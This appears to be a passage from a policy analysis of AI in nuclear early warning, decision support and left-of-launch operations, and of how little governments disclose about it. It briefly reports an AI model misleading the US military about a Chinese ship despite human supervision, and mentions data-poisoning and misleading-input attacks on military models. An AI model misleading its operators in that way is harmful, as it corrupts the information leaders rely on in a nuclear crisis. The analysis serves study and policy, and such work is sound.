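If the United States were planning a first strike, its leaders could deliberate for days because they would not have to decide before an incoming missile arrived. Making the final decision quickly would help them hit China's launchers before they moved. But if American missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher could still travel 21 km after a 90-second decision. The survival of China's missiles therefore depends more on the time between decision and impact than on how long American leaders take to decide.

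### Time saved and time taken away

During an attack, a leader has roughly

time to decide = flight time − time to warn − time to carry out the order

In Blair's example, the president has about seven minutes to decide. If AI shortened the warning process by two minutes, the president could have about nine. Horowitz argues that extra time would allow slower, more careful reasoning and reduce the pressure to act on a false alarm. The gain would be proportionally larger in an attack from a nearby submarine. But the president benefits only if officials leave the saved time free. They might instead use it to present more options, or set an earlier deadline so that more missiles can leave their silos.

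AI can also leave leaders less time for nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. Armies want to operate at "machine speed" so that they can act before an opponent decides what to do. Horowitz warns that a government losing a conventional war this quickly might fear that it would have no time for a considered nuclear decision, and might therefore adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire. But he adds that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat and that leaders dislike giving up control.

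Cyberattacks could create a similar rush. American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Chernavskikh and Palayer write that American warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, so a country that disabled one to win a conventional battle might seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

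Chernavskikh and Palayer's analysis for SIPRI deals mainly with AI outside nuclear systems. It divides decision-support software into programs that describe a situation, predict what will happen and recommend an action. All three can push a leader towards escalation. Even a description can mislead. Depp and Scharre give the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" has reason to look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that the sensor cannot support. Prediction is riskier still when it concerns intentions. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect software to be good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which depends on physics, but bad at predicting what a government has decided to do.

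The danger also depends on how each country organises its forces. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, while China and India have usually kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which gives them more time to find a mistake. China may be losing some of that protection if, as the Pentagon believes, it is moving towards a quick-counterstrike posture. Chernavskikh and Palayer recommend requiring several people to authorise a nuclear launch, which would catch more errors but use up some of the time that AI had saved.

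### Believing in the other side's AI

Software that does not work can still affect deterrence if a rival believes in it. If a country wants *R* launchers to survive an attack and expects a fraction *s* of them to survive, it needs

*N* = *R* / *s*

launchers in total. Suppose China wanted 20 to survive. If American forces could really destroy 60 percent, China would need 50. If Chinese planners believed the figure was 98 percent, they would want 1,000. They might instead decide to fire on warning, which costs less and is more dangerous. Either choice would worry American planners, who might not know the belief behind it.

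Washington could not easily correct the mistake. Publishing how often its software fails to find launchers would show China how to hide them, and Chinese planners might think the figures were a trick. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception, more than deliberate strategy, increasingly influence nuclear relations between the two countries. Official talks might narrow those gaps, but Noude reports that none have followed the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control.

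A country's confidence in its own AI also affects deterrence. A government that wrongly believed its AI could find all of its rival's launchers might take risks in a crisis, and discover its error only after attacking. If the AI did work but the rival doubted it, the rival might leave its launchers exposed.

Horowitz expects countries that are confident in their second-strike forces to avoid dangerous uses of AI, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as more likely to be tempted. The idea is reasonable but fits Russia poorly, which has about as many deployed warheads as the United States yet is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which suggests that confidence in a second strike is only part of the explanation.

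### Scharre and Depp's change of emphasis

Depp and Scharre wrote in 2024 that AI could make nuclear forces safer if governments set clear limits on it. They wanted the United States to reject any system that launches automatically, keep nuclear weapons off drones that can return to base, and seek agreements with other nuclear powers. They also asked what keeping a human "in the loop" would require in practice, including whether an officer would have to understand the data or could simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation to the president. They raised the possibility of a "dual algorithm" rule, under which two AI systems with different designs and training data would have to agree, much as infrared and radar data must now.

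Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited the article that June in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* and wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp considered China's 2024 statement on human control modest progress and a valuable first step.

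The review shifts attention from launch systems to intelligence without withdrawing the earlier argument. In 2024 Depp and Scharre presumed that AI would support the analysis behind decisions on nuclear use, and asked when that would be safe. By 2026 intelligence analysis was one of the Pentagon's main uses for AI, but their questions about nuclear decisions were still largely unanswered. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology similarly told The New York Times that AI will shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch, even though nobody is handing launch decisions to AI. The false report about the Chinese ship fits this concern. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model misled the military despite direct human supervision.

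### Attacking missiles before launch

Armed forces use the term "left of launch" for operations to stop a missile before it is fired, because these fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. They can include air strikes, jamming and cyberattacks on launchers, command networks or the crews' supply chain. CSIS's *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence* sets out the case for using AI in these operations. A missile launch needs a long series of preparations, and disrupting any one of them could prevent it. AI could pick out likely launch sites, predict the adversary's next moves and help commanders act in time. If the operation succeeded, the defender would not have to hit a fast missile in flight, perhaps surrounded by decoys.

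The case is most persuasive against a country with few missiles, or in a conventional war in which the enemy is already firing them. Using such operations to prevent a first nuclear launch is far riskier, because commanders would be acting on a guess about intentions. Suppose a country prepares its missiles for exercises 200 times for every time it prepares an attack. Software that recognised 95 percent of attack preparations and mistook 5 percent of exercises for them would give about ten false warnings for each correct one. In a crisis there might be only ten exercises for each real preparation. About two in three warnings would then be correct, but a defender that acted on the others would attack a nuclear force that was not about to fire.

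Chernavskikh and Palayer also warn that a country that expects to lose its nuclear weapons may use them first. Covert cyberattacks make this fear hard to calm, because the attacker can't reveal what it can disable without helping the other side repair it. Attacks on command networks could also stop a government from ordering its crews to stand down. An attacker trying to destroy only conventional weapons might hit nuclear ones by mistake, because some launchers, such as Russia's Iskander, can fire both.

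CSIS acknowledges the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation and calls for a careful balance. It also suggests that these operations could strengthen both pre-emption and strategic stability. Pre-emption and stability conflict when the target is a second-strike force, because the better the operation works, the less confident the other side can be that its weapons will survive if it waits.

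## What the public record shows and why it is thin

Outsiders can be fairly sure that American intelligence agencies use machine learning to search images. Some of the software behind American warning satellites probably uses it too. Outsiders know much less about the other eight nuclear-armed states. In 2024 SIPRI surveyed all nine and found information about AI in nuclear programmes "severely limited". It judged that none of its examples, most of them from conventional forces, was yet a fully operational advanced AI capability.

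### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Kind of evidence | What it can show about a system in use |
|---|---|
| Laws and budgets | What legislators expect, fear or pay for, but rarely whether the work succeeded |
| Solicitations and contracts | What a buyer lacked on a given date and whom it paid; a notice of acceptance also shows that operators have the software |
| Official speeches | The speaker's policy, and sometimes how many people use a named system |
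| Company claims | That a product exists and what its seller says is in it |
| Technical papers | How a method performed on particular data, and sometimes who is developing it |
| Reporting from unnamed sources | That an event or use probably happened, if several people with direct knowledge agree |
| Think-tank inference | What is plausible given other evidence, but no new facts about the system |

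The best public case for machine learning in launch detection is the SciTec software that a Space Force squadron accepted in September 2025. Outsiders learned from the company's statement that the software involved AI and from the Space Force's announcements that it was in use, and neither source established both facts.

General Cotton's Senate testimony six months earlier, however, seems to suggest that AI was not yet part of the nuclear architecture. In a passage that Hays quotes as a sign of growing momentum, Cotton saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". A commander would not normally say this about something already in place. But the SciTec software entered service after the testimony, and Cotton may not have counted the satellites' ground software as part of that architecture.

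Laws are weaker evidence of use. In section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and named the validation of messages from command authorities as one of them. This shows that Congress was worried, but not that anyone had built or even proposed software to validate such messages. Spending can be more informative. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was planning a $700 million programme to label satellite images, and the main reason to label images on that scale is to train and test models. Solicitations can even be evidence that a system is not in use, since the Pentagon would have had little reason to request a Synthesis Engine if it already had one.

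Company claims are hardest to judge when the customer is secret. According to SIPRI, the American company Rhombus Power says it alerted unnamed US government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. If true, this is an example of AI providing strategic warning, but the claim, like other forecasting claims, means little without a count of false alerts.

Some claims in the public record are reasonable inferences that add no facts. SIPRI reports that some experts studied a dataset of Chinese origin and concluded that China's military probably already uses deep learning to detect ships. The dataset is evidence that someone in China worked on the problem, but military use is the experts' judgement. According to a paper quoted by Defense One (2021), the Russian military sees AI as key to "improving its early warning ability". This describes what Russian officers want, though a reader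 could easily mistake it for a description of what they have.

### How claims change as people repeat them

Writers on AI and nuclear weapons often repeat that Russia is developing AI control for the S-500, a system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. SIPRI cites Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) for this. The article has one sentence on the subject, which says that the capability is in development and includes "threat assessment and damage prediction of a possible ballistic missile attack". It attributes many of its other statements to named officials or experts, but gives no source for this one.

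SIPRI sensibly added "reportedly" but left out the two functions, which are the only clue to whether the software has anything to do with warning. A program that assesses a missile threat might help leaders understand an attack, while one that only assigns interceptors to targets would not.

It is also unclear whether "AI" here means machine learning. Russian media have applied the term to air defence for years. Sputnik International's *Russia's S-400, Pantsir-S Air Defense Systems to Get Major AI Boost* (2018) repeated a newspaper report, based on unnamed defence ministry sources, that Russia had tested an automated control system with "elements of artificial intelligence". Sputnik International's *Which Russian Weapons Systems Have Built-In AI?* (2023) began with the "automatic mode" of another air-defence system, the S-350. An automatic mode can run entirely on written rules, so the S-500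 claim could describe a new learned model or an older kind of automation labelled as AI. According to www1.ru (2025), Russia's defence minister said in December 2025 that the first regiment equipped with the S-500 was on combat duty. The article mentions AI in connection with new drones.

The claim that India plans "50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites" comes from a speech on 28 December 2023 by S. Somanath, then head of the Indian space agency ISRO, which NDTV covered using a news agency's account. Somanath said India would launch 50 satellites in five years for "geo-intelligence", including tracking troop movements and imaging the country's borders every day. He separately said that satellites should get better at detecting changes, and that using more AI to analyse their data could reduce the amount they had to send to the ground.

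Two days later the Times of India ran the headline "ISRO plans 50 AI-based surveillance satellites". SIPRI cites that article and uses the term "AI-enabled". In the agency's account, Somanath described AI as something to bring in, but did not say that all 50 satellites would have it or mention detecting missile launches. The wording in the headline and SIPRI's text is still understandable, since sending down less data could well mean running AI on the satellites. By May 2025 the plan had grown to 52 satellites, according to The Week's *India to launch 52 spy satellites over next five years INSPACe chairman* (2025), which quoted an official on strengthening surveillance and involving private companies.

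A Russian announcement of December 2025 could easily be misread in the same way. According to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*, the Kremlin said its armaments programme for 2027–2036 would make wide use of new technologies, including AI. The next sentence listed the programme's priorities, beginning with strategic nuclear forces. Someone summarising the two sentences together might write that Russia plans to put AI in its nuclear forces. Russia may well do so, but the Kremlin did not say so in this statement.

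The announcement also appears in the OECD's AI monitor, a database of AI harms. Its entry, *Russia Discusses AI Development for National Defense* (2025), classes the news as a "hazard" because military AI could plausibly cause harm later, and notes that one of the articles describes only a plan. Anyone who counted such entries to measure how much AI armed forces use would also be counting plans.

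### The nine nuclear-armed states

In the table, "deployment" means an operator uses a system and some source identifies machine learning in it. "Development" means someone is building or testing one, and "interest" means officials have called for it or researchers are exploring it. For Britain, France, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, the evidence comes from SIPRI's 2024 survey and may be out of date.

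| State | Early warning | Related intelligence | Kinds of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probable deployment, in satellite ground software | Deployment: Maven searches satellite images and drone video | Official announcements and speeches, company claims |
| Russia | Interest, plus an unsourced report of development for the S-500 | Development: military users adapt civilian AI models | Kremlin statement, press, think tanks |
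| China | Development: a data platform on which researchers plan to train AI | Development, and probably deployment | Technical papers, company claims, press |
| Britain | None known | Development: AI to track submarines by sound, with the United States and Australia | Press |
| France | None known | Development, and possibly deployment: software that finds military equipment in satellite images | Contract, company claims |
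| India | Interest: deep learning for radar | Interest: AI to analyse satellite data | Official speech, press |
| Pakistan | None known | Interest: an air force research centre | Think tank |
| North Korea | None known | None known, though Kim Jong Un has urged AI for underwater drones | Press |
| Israel | None known | Deployment in conventional war | Think tank |

The newest official American account of China's warning system is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which the US Department of War wrote for Congress. It says China probably expanded its warning network in 2024 and early 2025 with two more satellites likely to carry infrared sensors. Large ground radars can probably confirm what the satellites detect. The section on nuclear forces does not credit any of this to AI, although the report's summary says China is accelerating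 its work on military AI in general.

The Pentagon's report also gives China's missile detection time with less certainty than some accounts of the report do. It says that China's satellites can "reportedly" detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and it does not name the source. The figure is plausible because a rocket plume is bright. The lack of any mention of AI is weak evidence of its absence, because American intelligence agencies might know of such software and keep the knowledge secret. The better source is therefore Chinese engineers' description of their data platform, in which AI training is a plan.

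Russia's use of AI is harder to assess. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, writes in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* that it is often difficult to tell whether the defence ministry has actually used AI-enabled systems, even in Ukraine. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russian developers adapt freely available models, including the Chinese Qwen and the American LLaMA, for military use. These models are useful for drones and battlefield software, but their adoption is little evidence of how Russia uses AI in missile warning. SIPRI cites Russian defence ministry researchers who think current AI is too opaque and too hard to control to be used easily in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based nuclear missiles. Their view is modest evidence that those forces were not using AI widely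 when the researchers wrote.

The French evidence is stronger than the British. Preligens, a French company whose software identifies military equipment in satellite images, had a data-processing contract with the defence ministry's procurement agency. SIPRI also describes work by the French atomic energy commission and the electronics company Thales on language models for military intelligence. Britain was studying language models for cyber defence and AI-generated training simulations, which have little to do with warning.

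SIPRI's newer publications show that AI has spread much faster in conventional war than in nuclear warning. The summary of its latest yearbook (SIPRI, 2026) lists AI-assisted targeting among the methods armed forces now routinely use. The yearbook's press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), describes nuclear modernisation in all nine nuclear-armed countries but does not report AI in any of their warning systems.

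"None known" means more for some countries than for others. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks for evidence, that a country uses machine learning in early warning. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders would have heard about it if so. If they have heard nothing, the chance becomes

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p* is 50 percent. For a country as open as the United States, *q* might be 60 percent, and a lack of public evidence would lower the estimate to 29 percent. For North Korea, *q* might be 5 percent, and the same lack of evidence would lower the estimate only to 49 percent. The United States is probably ahead of most of the other countries, but the table exaggerates its lead because Congress, public auditors and companies seeking investors publish the kinds of information that North Korea does not.

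### Why governments disclose so little

Governments classify most details of their warning systems, and nuclear secrecy is increasing. Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021 and confirmed that policy in 2025. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would do the same. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Governments that withhold their warhead numbers are unlikely to explain how their software sorts warning data.

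States also have reasons to mislead. A country whose software often misses cruise missiles would want to hide that from its rivals, and one with a mediocre system might gain by exaggerating what it can do. Companies seeking contracts and military researchers seeking funding have similar reasons to exaggerate. Even a sincere official statement may be false if subordinates have overstated a system's abilities. The Pentagon's report on China mentions faulty lids on missile silos and says that in March 2024 He Weidong, then one of China's most senior generals, criticised false reports made to the military leadership.

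The public record is also hard to interpret because much of the equipment, including the American warning satellites, serves both nuclear and conventional missions. A contractor that says its AI improves "missile warning" may mean either mission or both. A government can truthfully describe a project as conventional even if its results also reach people who would assess a nuclear attack. Outside analysts can wrongly count every military AI project as part of the nuclear system.

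Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Russian military writing distinguishes automation from "intellectualisation", which includes machine learning, but news stories can omit this distinction. Countries also define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. Su and colleagues note that in China the term mainly refers to the software of technical command systems. In the United States, it also covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision-making. If an American and a Chinese official both said that there was no AI in NC3, they could therefore be ruling out different things.

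American civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the absence of early warning from these lists is not evidence that it operates without AI. The White House budget office's guidance of April 2025, memorandum M-25-21, requires agencies to update their inventories every year but does not require the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to list individual uses. It also does not cover AI in national security systems, which federal law defines to include systems for intelligence and for the command and control of military forces. The exemption therefore applies to missile-warning software, whichever agency runs it. The Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, publishes an inventory but can leave out such systems too.

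### The case for secrecy

Some of this secrecy protects people. If the Space Force revealed that a filter wrongly rejected 10 percent of missiles with short engine burns, an adversary would know what kind of missile to build. Knowing the alarm threshold could help the adversary keep a small attack below it or set off false alarms at will.

Machine learning gives governments further reasons to be careful about what they disclose. SIPRI describes attacks in which someone corrupts a model's training data or feeds the model misleading inputs. Both attacks are easier for someone who knows what data the model uses. An attacker might also extract information about the training data from the model, and a military model's training data could include classified recordings.

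Uncertainty can also deter a surprise attack, because a government that does not know whether its cruise missiles would escape detection has less reason to risk one. But it can add to fears like those in Chinese military writing on American AI. Keeping the details of a warning system secret is therefore easier to defend than keeping its general limits secret, because the details mainly help an attacker.

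### What governments could disclose

Disclosure would help legislators and the public judge whether a government keeps its promises of human control. It would also make them less dependent on advertising, since almost everything the public now knows about the performance of American warning software comes from the companies that sell it or the military services that buy it. Some facts would help outsiders without being of much use to an attacker.

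Test standards are a good example. A government could publish how much evidence it requires before operators may use a learned filter, without publishing the data. Suppose it wanted 95 percent confidence that the filter rejected fewer than 1 percent of real launches. If the filter made no mistakes, the test would need *n* launches, where

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest such number is 299 if the standard allows no mistakes, and 473 if it allows one. If the Northrop Grumman trial had the same ratio of false to real events as daily operations, it would have included only about 83 real tracks, well short of either number. A published standard would show outsiders how demanding the test was without revealing which missiles the sensors had recorded.

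Such a number could still mislead, because results from 299 launches of familiar missiles are weak evidence of how a system would handle a new one. The standard should therefore also require a test on missile families withheld from the training data. The government could publish that requirement and keep the results for each family secret. A public standard could lead companies to design for the test, but inspectors can reduce that risk by keeping the test cases secret and changing them regularly.

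A government could also publish the categories of error it counts. For a warning system, these might include real launches the software rejected, false tracks it passed to operators, duplicate reports, wrong missile types and alarms caused by test data. The list would show whether the government was counting missed launches as carefully as false alarms. Annual totals would be more useful, and Hart and Goldwater's 1980 count of threat conferences is a precedent. Totals for each sensor would be more sensitive because they could reveal which sensor was performing poorly, so a government might publish only a combined figure, rounded or a few years late.

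The most useful disclosure might be a list of functions that AI may not perform. For example, a government could declare that:

- no learned model may delete a track before conventional software has checked it
- a single model's reading of infrared and radar data does not count as two confirmations
- no text written by a language model may enter an attack assessment without a person comparing it with the original reports
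- no software may release a warning of nuclear attack to national leaders without an officer's approval

These statements would help an attacker little, since they do not reveal a threshold, a blind spot or a miss rate. They would also be much clearer than a promise to keep a human "in the loop". Su and colleagues likewise want governments to support general principles with concrete measures such as safety standards.

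Rivals could not check such a list, but it would be more credible from Washington, London or Paris than from Moscow or Pyongyang, because lying is riskier where auditors with security clearance, legislators or former employees might expose it. If a government later found software that performed a ruled-out function more safely than people did, it would have to change the list in public. Some officials will consider that a reason not to publish one, but a rival that saw the change would at least know to ask about it.

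Secretive governments sometimes share specific facts when silence could be dangerous. Before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, China notified the United States, France, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, though not Japan or the Philippines, according to the Pentagon's report. China and Russia have also agreed to tell each other about some launches. A launch notice reveals little about the missile, and it lowers the risk that someone will mistake a test for an attack.

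Statements about warning software would need a similar channel. According to SIPRI, there was no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear systems as of 2025. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at a summit in September 2026, and a SIPRI essay (2026) makes recommendations for the follow-up talks. Each government could begin those talks by explaining what it counts as AI and which systems it considers part of nuclear command, without revealing anything about its sensors. Without these definitions, Washington and Beijing could interpret even an honest list of excluded functions differently.
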